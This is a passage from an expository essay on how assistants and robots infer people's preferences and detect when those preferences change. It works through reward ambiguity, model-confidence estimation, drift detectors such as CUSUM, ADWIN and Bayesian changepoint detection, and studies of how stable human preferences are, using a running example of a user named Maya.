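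The same problem can arise even when the model isn't missing a feature. Suppose Maya usually takes a train route with a tight connection instead of a slower direct one, and misses the connection one time in ten. Her choices show at most how much better the tight route is for her on average, say by 1 unit. Perhaps it is worth 1 more than the direct route whether or not she makes the connection. Or perhaps it is worth 2 more when she makes the connection and 8 less when she misses it, since 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 is also 1. Both accounts predict the same choices as long as she misses one connection in ten. If the railway gets worse and she misses three in ten, the tight route is still better by 1 on the first account but worse by 1 on the second.

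Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this kind. Under the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity in a learned reward does no harm as long as the reward is used where it was learned. If the chances of each action leading to each outcome change, the learned reward is no longer guaranteed to favour what the person wants. On their 0-to-1 scale of distance between rewards, the worst case is 1 however small the change in those chances. For example, with values of 12 for a good trip and −98 for a missed connection, a rise in missed connections from 10 to 11 per cent can reverse the preferred route. Few people mind a missed connection that much, and an assistant can reasonably assume that Maya doesn't. But that assumption has to come from general knowledge about people, because her record of choices can't supply it.

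### Measuring how well a model explains someone

Roboticists had a pressing reason to detect bad models of people, because a drone that mispredicts a pedestrian may fly into them. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. In the simplest case, its model assumes that the person is taking the shortest path to a known spot. Each possible step gets a score Q, which is minus the sum of the step's length and the distance that would remain after it. The scores then determine probabilities:

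P(action) ∝ exp(β · Q(action))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

β controls how strongly the scores matter. If someone is 5 metres from the goal, a one-metre step straight towards it scores −5 and a one-metre step sideways about −6.1. At β = 10, the straight step is about 59,000 times as probable as the sideways one. At β = 0.05, it is only about 6 per cent more probable, so the drone has to allow for the person going almost anywhere. Earlier researchers had treated β as a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treated it as *model confidence*, a measure of how well the robot's model explains what the person is doing. Someone who swerves to avoid a coffee spill may be perfectly rational, even though the model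 can't explain the swerve because it doesn't include the spill.

The robot re-estimates β with Bayes' rule as it watches. It assigns a probability to each of roughly ten possible values. After each step, it multiplies each value's probability by how likely the step was under that value, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Between steps, it also moves the probabilities slightly closer to equal, so older evidence gradually counts for less.

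Maya's choices illustrate the calculation if the score difference stays at 1.39, the value that fitted her first 20 choices, and β can only be 1 or 0. She picks the brief answer with probability 0.8 at β = 1, and with probability 0.5 at β = 0, where the scores have no effect. If an assistant starts out treating the two values as equally likely, her first 20 choices, 16 of them brief, raise its belief in β = 1 to 98 per cent. Her last ten, three of them brief, lower it to 24 per cent. If the assistant had completely forgotten the first 20 choices by then, its belief would be below 1 per cent.

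To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive β with two fixed values, 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal that the model included, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill missing from the model, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its own goal sooner than the fixed versions, which both came closer to the person. In a third setting, people walked to two goals that the model included and then to one that it didn't. The three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone finished several seconds faster.

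### From predicting a walk to learning an objective

Bobu and colleagues applied the same idea to a robot that has to learn what someone wants it to do, which is closer to an assistant's position than a drone that only has to avoid people. Their program computes a joint probability distribution over β and the weights θ on the three features. The weights need a fixed overall size, because doubling all of them and halving β would leave every prediction the same. If some set of weights explains a person's input well, the probability concentrates on those weights and a high β. If no set does, the probability spreads over all possible weights at the lowest values of β, which indicates that something is missing.

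Twelve people gave demonstrations by moving the arm themselves. When they tried to keep it away from the laptop, which the model included, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right weights. Confidence was low for every set of weights when they tried to keep the arm away from their own bodies and its path was mostly unrelated to the laptop.

By the robot's formula, the best way to keep the cup close to the table is to lower it straight to table height and hold it there. In their demonstrations, most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration fitted several sets of weights, though all 12 together pointed to the right one. The model had the correct feature but poorly described how people act on it. Bobu and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model, since both lower β.

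They also studied corrections, in which someone pushes the arm while it is moving. There β depends on wasted effort. The program works out the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the weight the person places on saving effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so the two pushes nearly match and β̂ is large. Someone straightening a tilted cup also moves it up or down a little, but pushes much harder than that change in height requires, so β̂ is small.

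The program then scales its learning by the probability that its features explain the push. With a fixed β, a robot that has no feature for tilt learns something false about table height each time a person straightens the cup. An assistant that tracks only length would likewise conclude that Maya wants shorter emails every time she cuts something from one.

In the main study, 12 participants corrected a robot arm that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot's objective included the relevant feature in only half the tasks. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the one with a fixed β, but the two did not differ significantly when it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, although they did not rate it significantly better at completing the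 task or understanding what they wanted.

These are small studies of simple movements. More importantly, the experimenters told people what to teach and kept it fixed. Nobody's preference could change, so a low β in these studies pointed to a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues left the case of people who change their minds to future work.

### How long detection takes

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how quickly a robot could detect that its model of a person had failed. They treated the person's movements as steering the robot's belief, and searched for the movements that would most quickly make the robot 90 per cent confident that β = 0. In a simulated bookshop, where the robot started with even odds and observed the person about every 0.45 seconds, this took 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations.

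That is the best case, in which the person happens to act in the most revealing way. Detection took longer when the robot started out confident in its model, and in cramped corners, where every step that avoided the shelves fit heading for the door about as well as heading somewhere else.

The same calculation can be done for Maya's choices, where each detailed pick multiplies the odds on β = 0 by 2.5. From even odds, three detailed picks in a row would take the assistant past 90 per cent. After her first 20 choices it would need seven in a row, because by then it has good reason to trust the model. Her actual last ten choices include three brief picks and leave it at 76 per cent. If the assistant shows her two versions once a week, ten weeks of evidence have not been enough to reach the threshold. Some questions also give no evidence about whether the model works, because both versions are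 equally good for her and the model predicts an even split at any β.

Later work applied the method to stronger predictors. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) attached a β to a neural network that predicts how other cars will move, so that low confidence widens the range of movements the robot car prepares for. In one simulated case, a human driver made an unexpected U-turn, and the robot car detected the possible collision two seconds earlier than it did without the method.

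### What a low β leaves open

All this work was about reacting in time. A drone doesn't need to know why its model of a pedestrian has stopped working, and it can forget old evidence without much loss. An assistant needs that evidence to tell whether a person's preferences have changed or its model of her was wrong from the start, because a low β shows only that the model explains her badly now, not whether it ever explained her well.

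Keeping the whole history of β would help, but only to a limited extent. Maya's β was high for 20 choices and then fell. This would happen if she had liked brevity and changed her mind, or if she had wanted sources throughout and the upgrade had moved them. An early high β shows that the model predicted well under the early conditions, but that can mean little, as with the program that was so confident about the laptop. A β that was low from the beginning is more informative because it suggests model error or a lot of choice noise. Even then, as in the *PEARL* experiment, the existing errors may hide a change.

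A more mechanical limitation is that, when the scores are fixed and β cannot go below 0, the method can represent indifference but not a reversed preference. Maya's last ten choices lean towards the detailed answer, but the closest the method can get is to treat her as choosing at random. It would estimate much the same β for someone who had reversed her preference as for someone who had started clicking at random. Estimating the weights along with β avoids this, provided that the permitted weights include the opposite preference. Bobu and colleagues allowed only positive weights in their demonstrations, for practical reasons.

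Making the model richer doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. As they point out, a sufficiently flexible model will nearly always have some setting that explains a single demonstration, with anything left over treated as slight noise. Only a large and varied set of observations can show that no single setting explains them all. Thirty choices between brief and detailed answers are not very varied.

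### Which mistakes about choice corrupt the inferred preference

No behavioural model is exactly right. According to Skalse and Abate, how wrong a model can be before the inferred preferences become useless depends on what one wants to know. Suppose the assistant uses the exponential formula and only needs to find out what Maya would most like to do in each situation. The inference works if she takes each available action at least some of the time and her best action more often than any other, even if she is much noisier than the formula assumes or noisy in a different pattern.

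The requirement is far stricter if the assistant must correctly rank all the ways it might behave, not just identify the best one. The formula then tolerates only a wrong value of β. Methods that assume people always choose perfectly are the most fragile, and tolerate no error by either standard.

An assistant that assumes the wrong discount rate can badly misjudge what a person values. Suppose a detailed answer takes Maya 1 unit of effort today and brings a benefit of 3 tomorrow, and that she counts tomorrow's benefits at half their value. The answer is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 to her. An assistant that knows the effort and this net value, but assumes no discounting, will infer a benefit of only 1.5. Later it could give her the same benefit on the same day for 2 units of effort. She would gain 1 and accept, but the assistant calculates a loss of 0.5 and never offers it. Skalse and Abate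 prove that, for a wide class of behavioural models, even a mild error in the discount rate can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate also show that a small error in the observed behaviour does not guarantee a small error in the inferred preference. For example, a person who picks the brief answer 51 per cent of the time and one who picks it 49 per cent of the time behave almost identically, but their preferences, though weak, are opposite. These worst-case theorems don't show how often such cases arise. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models did cause large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

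A learner cannot solve this problem by also learning the behavioural model from the person's record and choosing the simplest combination of model and preferences that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in 2018. Skalse and Abate report the result as showing that such a learner always faces degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but get the preferences wrong.

When Maya picks a detailed answer, she may like detail and be choosing what she likes. She may also like brevity and reliably choose the opposite of what she likes, or have no preference and follow a fixed habit of choosing the longer text. All three explanations fit every choice she makes, and none takes much longer to write down than the others. The true explanation of a real person's choices, with her particular mixture of wishes, moods and bad habits, is probably longer than any of them. Simplicity is a fairly good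 reason to expect a person's preferences to change rarely, but it doesn't help us decide which part of her behaviour is preference and which part is error.

So separating preferences from errors requires something besides the choices. One way is to decide in advance which errors are possible. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) allows for five: giving too little weight to later consequences, looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating the previous action, and occasional lapses unrelated to any preference. It estimates the strength of these tendencies together with the preferences, so that a habit of repetition, for instance, is less likely to be mistaken for a preference.

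The subjects were language models playing games about shared resources, under instructions that described 24 different sets of priorities. Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than more restricted models did, and the inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, with some divergences. That is encouraging, but real people don't come with instructions to check the inferred preferences against. The method also assumes a particular list of errors, and if Maya's real quirk isn't on it, the model may count the quirk as a preference.

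### When context restores consistency

Someone who asks for opposite things on different days may look changeable or careless when their preferences consistently depend on context. *CUPID* tests whether language models can find that context. Kim and colleagues built 756 interaction histories around 252 invented people. Each history has eight earlier conversations and a new request. In every conversation, the simulated user mentions something relevant, such as a colleague, a place or a tool, and reveals the associated preference by complaining about drafts until one is right. The language model has to infer which preference applies to the new request.

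The histories come in three groups of 252 each. Every history contains at least one earlier conversation with the same context and preference as the new request. The "consistent" group requires nothing more. The "contrastive" group adds a conversation in which the user wants the opposite in a different context. In the "changing" group, the user used to want the opposite in the *same* context. An assistant that ignored context would see contradictory preferences in both of the last two groups, so it could not tell a user with two stable preferences from one who had changed.

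Kim and colleagues tested ten models, all from early 2025 or earlier. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current assistants' abilities, but the mistakes are still instructive. The best of the ten, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 56 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and irrelevant parts of a preference. It scored 76 when given only the conversations that shared the current preference, so much of the difficulty was in working out which past conversations were relevant. Among 50 low-scoring answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1, 86 per cent had taken a preference from the wrong context.

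Eight of the ten models did best on the "changing" histories, which Kim and colleagues had expected to be hard. On closer analysis, the models seemed to favour the most recent conversations, which tend to be the right ones when a user has changed. Favouring recent conversations will look like skill at tracking change, but it fails for a researcher who worked with Dr. Park yesterday and is writing with Dr. Chen today.

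The invented users were more helpful than real ones because they named the relevant context in every opening request. Maya, for example, is unlikely to mention that she is at home. An assistant could guess the contexts and split her record by place, time of day, subject and so on, but each split leaves fewer choices to learn from. Ten contexts would leave three choices in each, and the assistant would have replaced misspecification with parameter error.

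## Detecting that predictions have started to fail

An assistant must detect that its predictions about Maya are failing before it can investigate why. Even a good user model mispredicts some of her choices, sometimes several in a row. Factory engineers faced this problem long ago when they had to distinguish a machine that always makes slightly uneven parts from one that has slipped out of adjustment. Their methods work fairly well for people, but Maya's assistant may record only one choice a week, while a factory can measure thousands of parts a day.

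### What can change in a stream of choices

Let x be everything the assistant records about a situation, such as the subject of Maya's question, and let y be what she picks. P(x) is how often each situation comes up, and P(y|x) is how likely each pick is in a given situation. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), and covariate shift is a change in P(x) alone. Many authors use "concept drift" for both, calling changes in P(y|x) "real" and changes in P(x) alone "virtual".

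*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of someone who reads property news while looking for a flat. Articles on houses to live in are relevant to this reader, and articles on holiday homes are not. If a new editor changes the style of the articles, the reader still wants the same kind. Real drift occurs if the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, because articles on holiday homes become relevant and articles on houses to live in no longer are.

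Suppose Maya picks the brief answer for 95 per cent of her coding questions and 20 per cent of her medical ones. If four in five of her questions are about code, she picks brief answers 80 per cent of the time overall. If the mix reverses, her overall rate falls to 35 per cent, although she would answer every individual question as before. This is covariate shift for an assistant that records the subject of each question, but concept drift for one that records only her choices. Widmer and Kubat (1993) used "virtual drift" to mean something close to this, an apparent change that comes from an incomplete representation of the data. Later authors gave the term several other meanings.

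In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) describe real drift as present if the date still helps to predict y once x is known. This suggests a test. Gama and colleagues describe a system from the 1990s, Splice, that used the same idea. It gave a decision tree the date as an extra input, and if the date helped the tree predict, Splice treated this as a sign that some hidden context had changed.

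### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift can be sudden, as when Maya starts a new job on a Monday and wants fuller answers from that day on. It can also be gradual, as when a reader starts reading about holiday homes but keeps going back to the old topic for a while. Some authors distinguish this from *incremental* drift, in which the preference itself passes through intermediate stages, as when Maya wants slightly longer answers each month. Slow drift is hard to catch early because its first signs look like noise.

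In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns. If Maya wants brief answers on weekdays and long ones at weekends, a detector that doesn't record the day could raise an alarm every Saturday and every Monday. Her preference is context-dependent, and recording the day would stop the alarms. To account for seasonal patterns, *SIFT* (2026), a study of search filters at Airbnb, compared each guest's behaviour in two separate twelve-month periods that covered the same seasons. Otherwise a guest who books ski trips in winter and beaches in summer would seem to change twice a year. Several guests used the same kind of capacity filter in both years but set it to a larger number in the second. They could have had a bigger family or a new liking for space, and the search log doesn't show which.

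A single odd choice is not drift. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, note that a new pattern has to stay stable for some time before a detector can tell it from noise. *PaperFlow* (2026), a system that recommends research papers, applies this rule to individual readers. It does not register a change in a reader's interests from a single click, and it limits how far any topic's weight can shift in one round. The same limit would make an assistant slow to adapt if Maya's preference really changed overnight.

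### CUSUM: adding up the misses

The simplest control charts test each observation separately. This suits a measurement that can be far off, but a single miss by Maya's user model is never unusual enough to signal a change. The *cumulative sum* procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, combines evidence from many observations. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory.

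CUSUM needs to know the normal error rate and the error rate to watch for. Suppose the assistant predicts that Maya will always pick the brief answer. In her first 20 choices it was wrong 4 times, so take 20 per cent as normal and 60 per cent as the feared rate. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Start the sum at 0.
2. After an error, add ln 3 ≈ 1.10, because an error is three times as probable at the feared rate as at the normal one (0.6/0.2).
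3. After a correct prediction, subtract ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because a correct prediction is half as probable at the feared rate (0.4/0.8).
4. If the sum falls below 0, set it back to 0.
5. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen threshold, here 3.

The formula is W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ_n), where W_n is the sum after n choices and ℓ_n is the amount for the latest choice. If the assistant's next five predictions are an error, an error, a success, an error and an error, the sum goes 1.10, 2.20, 1.50, 2.60, 3.70, and the alarm goes off at the fifth choice. Three errors in a row would also set it off.

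The fourth step keeps a good history from hiding a new problem. At the normal error rate, the sum falls by about 0.33 per choice on average. Without the floor at 0, it would be near −33 after 100 choices, and at the feared rate it would need almost 90 more choices to return to 0. The robot's confidence in its model had a mild form of this flaw, because lowering it took more evidence after a long good record.

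Maya's last ten choices include seven errors and three successes. Whatever their order, CUSUM would raise an alarm by her 28th choice, since five errors and three successes bring the sum to 3.41. CUSUM is good at finding the change it is set up to find, but it can miss smaller ones. The sum tends to rise only if the error rate is above about 39 per cent. If Maya's preference shifted a little and the error rate went from 20 to 35 per cent, the sum would still tend to fall, and an alarm would come only by chance.

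### ADWIN: comparing the old part of a window with the new

Often nobody knows what error rate to fear. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed a detector, ADWIN, that doesn't need one. It keeps a window of recent results and adjusts the window's length to the data, so the designer doesn't have to guess how fast things change. To use it on Maya's choices, write 1 for a brief pick and 0 for a detailed one:

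1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Consider the ways of cutting the window into an older part and a newer part, and compare the averages of the two parts.
3. If the averages differ by more than a limit, drop the older part and check again.
4. If no cut passes the limit, keep everything and let the window grow.

In the form that Gama and colleagues give, the limit is

ε = √( (1/(2m)) · ln(4|W|/δ) )

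Here |W| is the number of results in the window, m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and δ controls how easily the detector reacts, with smaller values making it stricter. The harmonic mean is small if either part is short, so a handful of new results must differ greatly from the old ones before the detector drops anything from the window. The logarithm includes |W| because a longer window can be cut in more places, and each cut is another chance to find a difference by accident.

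Cutting Maya's record after choice 20 gives averages of 0.8 and 0.3, a difference of 0.5. With δ = 0.05, m is about 13.3 and the limit is 0.54, so this cut fails and ADWIN keeps the old choices. Whether another cut passes depends on the order of her picks. CUSUM, by contrast, is sure to raise an alarm on these choices, because its designer specifies in advance which way the rate will move and roughly how far. ADWIN assumes neither, nor any particular distribution. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on how often ADWIN raises false alarms and misses changes, and bounds that hold without those assumptions require more data.

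### Bayesian detection: how long since the last change?

CUSUM and ADWIN either raise an alarm or don't. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) instead describes a method that computes a probability for every possible date of the last change. The *run length*, r, is the time since that change. If Maya's preferences last changed eight choices ago, r is 8, and only those eight choices give information about what she wants now.

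The method updates its beliefs about r after each new choice x_t with the formula

P(r_t, x_{1:t}) = Σ P(r_t | r_{t−1}) · P(x_t | r_{t−1}, x^{(r)}) · P(r_{t−1}, x_{1:t−1})

The sum runs over all the previous run lengths. The last factor is the old belief, and the middle one is how well the choices in that run, x^{(r)}, predict the new choice. The first factor is H if the run ends and r goes back to 0, and 1 − H if the run grows by one. Dividing the results by their total turns them into probabilities.

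H is the *hazard rate*, the chance that a change happens at any given step. If changes come on average once every λ choices and are equally likely at any time, H is 1/λ. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) points out that a smaller λ makes the detector more sensitive, but the choice of λ matters more for Maya than that might suggest.

Say the assistant treats her first 20 choices as a single run, and she then picks three detailed answers in a row. If every possible rate was equally likely at the start, the old run gives the first of these picks a probability of 5/22, or 23 per cent. A new run, with no data yet, gives it 50 per cent. Continuing the calculation through all three picks gives these results:

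| Hazard rate | Meaning at one choice a week | Probability of a change since choice 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | a change about every ten weeks | 72 per cent |
| 1/50 | about one change a year | 30 per cent |
| 1/200 | about one change every four years | 9 per cent |

The same three picks can therefore support a confident alarm or almost none, depending on the hazard rate, which is the assistant's prior belief about how often people change. Thousands of observations would soon outweigh that belief, but with only three, it mostly determines the answer.

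Adams and MacKay tried the method on the dates of major coal-mine explosions between 1851 and 1962, and marked the introduction of the 1887 Coal Mines Regulations Act on their plot. The calculation can date a change in the rate of explosions, but suggesting a cause requires knowledge of mining history. Similarly, if the method dates a break to the week Maya changed jobs, an assistant needs to know about her life to suggest a cause.

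### False alarms and delay

Every detector has a setting that trades false alarms against delay. In the CUSUM example, a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about once every 100 choices on average when nothing has changed. If the error rate jumps to 60 per cent, the alarm comes after about 7 choices. Lowering the threshold to 2 shortens the delay to about 4.4 choices, but false alarms then come about once every 29 choices.

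This trade-off works well in a factory, because raising the threshold by 1 makes false alarms more than three times as rare and delays detection by fewer than three observations. Xie and colleagues illustrate how much the sampling rate matters with a change too small to see in a plot. CUSUM detected it after 60 observations, which take one second at 60 observations per second and two months at one per day.

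For Maya, with one recorded choice a week, a threshold of 3 means a delay of seven weeks and a false alarm about every two years. If her preference changed about once every two years, roughly half the alarms would be false. A threshold of 2 would shorten the delay to about a month, but most alarms would then be false. A company that used a threshold of 3 for 10,000 users whose preferences hadn't changed would get about 100 false alarms a week.

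Standard methods can fail outright on so little data. The control-chart detectors that Gama and colleagues describe rely on an approximation meant for more than 30 results, and Maya has given 30 in total. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) tested detectors on 11 data streams, the shortest of which had 1,600 samples. At one choice a week, Maya would need about 30 years to supply that many. They also point out that a pattern that ends after very few samples may be undetectable in principle.

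One remedy is to use information about other people. In the experiments that flipped users' preferences, *PEARL* did better when it had features describing each user, by up to 2.9 points when only part of the population had flipped, because the features helped it work out which users had shifted. This could help with Maya too, but the assistant would then be basing its conclusion that she has changed partly on changes in people like her. Another approach is to choose carefully which situations to check. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) addresses the case where a change affects only some situations and feedback is scarce. Feedback is often scarce even when there are many conversations, because an assistant that sends Maya one answer and hears nothing back doesn't learn whether she would have preferred a different one.

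Detectors are also hard to evaluate because real records seldom show when a change happened. Gower-Winter and colleagues warn against judging a detector by whether predictions improve after it resets the model, because frequent retraining on recent data often improves predictions whether or not anything has changed. In their tests, a forest of decision trees that periodically retrained on everything it had seen had a median rank of 3 among 22 methods, while the simpler learners with separate drift detectors had median ranks between 9 and 16. They attribute most of the difference to the type of learner. Regular retraining may therefore be a good enough substitute for detection if only accuracy matters, but it doesn't help an assistant determine whether its old notes were ever true.

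Simulated users come with a record of their changes. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) plans each change before generating any conversation, specifying the old value, the new value, the session after which it applies, and how openly the user will show it. About 10 per cent of its users never change, so any alarm that one of them has changed is false. Researchers can therefore count both missed changes and false alarms, at least for simulated users.

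### Errors without a change, and changes without errors

Even a perfectly timed alarm shows only that the predictions are now failing more often. Gama and colleagues write that, at the warning stage of one common detector, the rise in errors may come from noise, drift or a small deficiency in the model, though a larger deficiency could also cause it.

*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) examines the link between errors and drift mathematically. In one example, points lie on a square, and each point's correct label depends on whether its two coordinates have the same sign. A learner that can only draw a straight line first sees the left half of the square, where a horizontal line separates the labels perfectly. It then sees the right half, where the labels above and below that line are reversed. It gets every point there wrong,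 even though the rule that produced the labels has not changed.

Suppose that at work Maya wants brief answers to technical questions and detailed answers to general ones, and at home she wants the opposite. Her user model records both the place and the type of question, but it can only add their effects together. While she uses the assistant at work, the model learns that technical questions call for brief answers, and its predictions are always right. When she starts using the assistant at home, they are always wrong. Any reasonable detector would quickly raise an alarm, but the assistant would be mistaken to take the alarm as evidence that Maya had changed. The models in the earlier examples went wrong because they had no record of where she was, whereas this one has the record but can't represent how her preferences for each type of question depend on place.

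To test how common such failures are, Hinder and colleagues also took 11 standard datasets, changed only the mix of inputs, and measured the accuracy of eight kinds of model. Accuracy fell significantly in all but two combinations, where the results were inconclusive. Training on data from both periods helped decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods most, while three simpler models, two of them linear, gained nothing. The flexible models' failures were therefore closer to parameter error, while the rigid models' failures were closer to misspecification.

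Errors can also rise when the best prediction for every question is the same as before. If Maya is rushed for a month and clicks carelessly, the user model will be wrong more often, and no other model would do better. Hinder and colleagues prove that a rising error rate is reliable evidence for retraining only if the lowest achievable error stays constant. If it varies, the error rate can rise when retraining would not help, or fail to rise when it would.

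A detector can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a real change that leaves the error rate the same. Suppose the assistant always predicts that Maya will pick the brief answer, and a fifth of her questions are about medicine and another fifth about law. At first she wants detail only on medicine, so the assistant is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Then she stops wanting detail on medicine and starts wanting it on law. The assistant is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, so no detector that uses only its errors, including CUSUM, can detect the change, even though her preference has reversed on two-fifths of her questions. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024), which looks for leaks in water networks, describes the same weakness, where a model too simple for the data can smooth over a change so that its errors don't reveal it.

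For these reasons, Hinder and colleagues call the connection between a model's errors, the need to adapt it and real drift "rather vague". They advise against using errors to monitor for drift in general, and recommend watching the data directly. For a person, this solves only part of the problem because, as Gower-Winter and colleagues note, detectors that use only the inputs can find changes in P(x) but not in P(y|x). Watching the subjects of Maya's questions would reveal a move from code to medicine, but not that she now wants a different response to the same question.

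### Watching the questions and the errors together

Monitoring both gives a more informative alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method based on betting. The system gives each new case a score for how strange it is, such as the gap between the prediction and the outcome, and ranks that score among the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, and nobody can make money on average by betting on the next one. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new rank. A large profit is evidence that the data have changed, because if they haven't, the chance of ever multiplying the money by 100 is at most 1 per cent. That limit holds however long the system runs, whereas CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

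The system places a second set of bets on the inputs alone. Prinster and colleagues illustrate how the two sets work together with a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. If the patients become somewhat younger, the second set of bets detects the change, and the system gives more weight to earlier patients who resemble the new ones. It doesn't need to raise an alarm, because the model already predicts well for young patients. If the patients become much older than any earlier patients, reweighting can't help, and the system raises an alarm that it attributes to extreme covariate shift. If a new microbe makes children sicker while the ages stay the same, the main bets make money and the second set doesn't, and the system reports a change in P(y|x).

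With Maya, this would help an assistant distinguish new subjects from new answers about familiar ones. It would be slow, because in the version Prinster and colleagues use, the money can grow by at most half with each observation. Multiplying it by 100 therefore takes at least 12 choices, even if every one is as strange as possible. The assistant can also account only for the inputs it records, so it would still diagnose a change in P(y|x) after an unrecorded move from office to home, or if her brother borrowed the account and asked the kind of questions she asks.

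## How often people's preferences change, and how noisy their answers are

After Maya picked three detailed answers in a row, the Bayesian detector gave a 72, 30 or 9 per cent probability of a change, depending on the assumed rate at which people change. With so few observations, an assistant needs a realistic estimate of that rate. It also needs to know how often people answer the same question differently when nothing has changed, or it will mistake noise for change. The rate of change is harder to find because, as Li and colleagues point out, studies of life events have followed broad personality traits over years, not the everyday preferences that an assistant serves.

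### Ratings before and after a planned event

Li and colleagues ran a study to fill that gap and to make the simulated users in HorizonBench change about as often as real people do. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. In each survey they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how much they liked spicy food or competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they expected to do before the next survey, picked six preferences that it might change, and rated those. Two weeks later they said whether the event had taken place and rated the six preferences again. The full dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

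Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, for example from 2 to 5. That happened after 17.5 per cent of the 470 events that had taken place or were under way (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9). This share depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 45.7 per cent with a threshold of two points and 6.6 per cent with four. The range of two to five matches the simulator, which changes that many preferences at a time, but it excludes events that moved all six ratings and events that completely reversed only one preference.

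Some of this movement must be noise, since people don't always give the same feeling the same number. If nobody's preferences changed, and each rating independently had a 13 per cent chance of moving three points or more, about 18 per cent of events would still meet the definition, which is about the same as the reported figure. But large moves tended to occur together, which counts against independent noise as the whole explanation. Qualifying events had an average of 2.61 moved ratings, compared with the 2.2 expected from independent noise at that level. Events that really change people would produce such clusters, but so would a few careless participants.

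Participants whose plans fell through could serve as a comparison group, which would help to settle this. If their ratings changed just as often, the events can't have been responsible. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of their estimate and report no separate figure for them. They also don't report how much the 52 regular ratings changed between surveys, which would show how stable preferences are when no particular event bears on them. They have released the data, so other researchers can work out both. The later surveys also kept asking about preferences linked to earlier events. A lasting change should still be visible a month later, whereas a noisy rating should tend to move back toward its earlier level.

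About 87 per cent of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were between 18 and 39. People who rate things for a living may answer more consistently, or more hastily, than other people.

Even so, the study gives a rough idea of the rate. If 17.5 per cent of events moved an average of 2.61 ratings out of six, then about 8 per cent of the event-linked ratings made a large move as part of such a cluster. For someone who has a relevant new experience every fortnight, that is about one large move per preference every six months. The true rate for an ordinary preference in an ordinary month is probably lower, because some of the movement is noise and because participants chose preferences that they expected the event to affect. About one change a year, the middle row of the detector's table, seems a more sensible starting point for Maya's taste in answers than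 one every ten weeks. The assistant should raise that estimated rate if she mentions a new job.

### The same question twice

A cleaner way to measure noise is to repeat a question so soon that a real change is unlikely. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. It repeated six of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout to make them harder to recognise.

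In their second study, participants gave their more usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the three easy repeated pairs, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three hard ones. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, while the second would gain only 10 but had an elderly dependent and had waited longer. Accidental selections probably explain little of the difference between easy and hard pairs, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time.

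Those percentages make people look more consistent than they are. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time will contradict herself 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14) when asked the same question twice.

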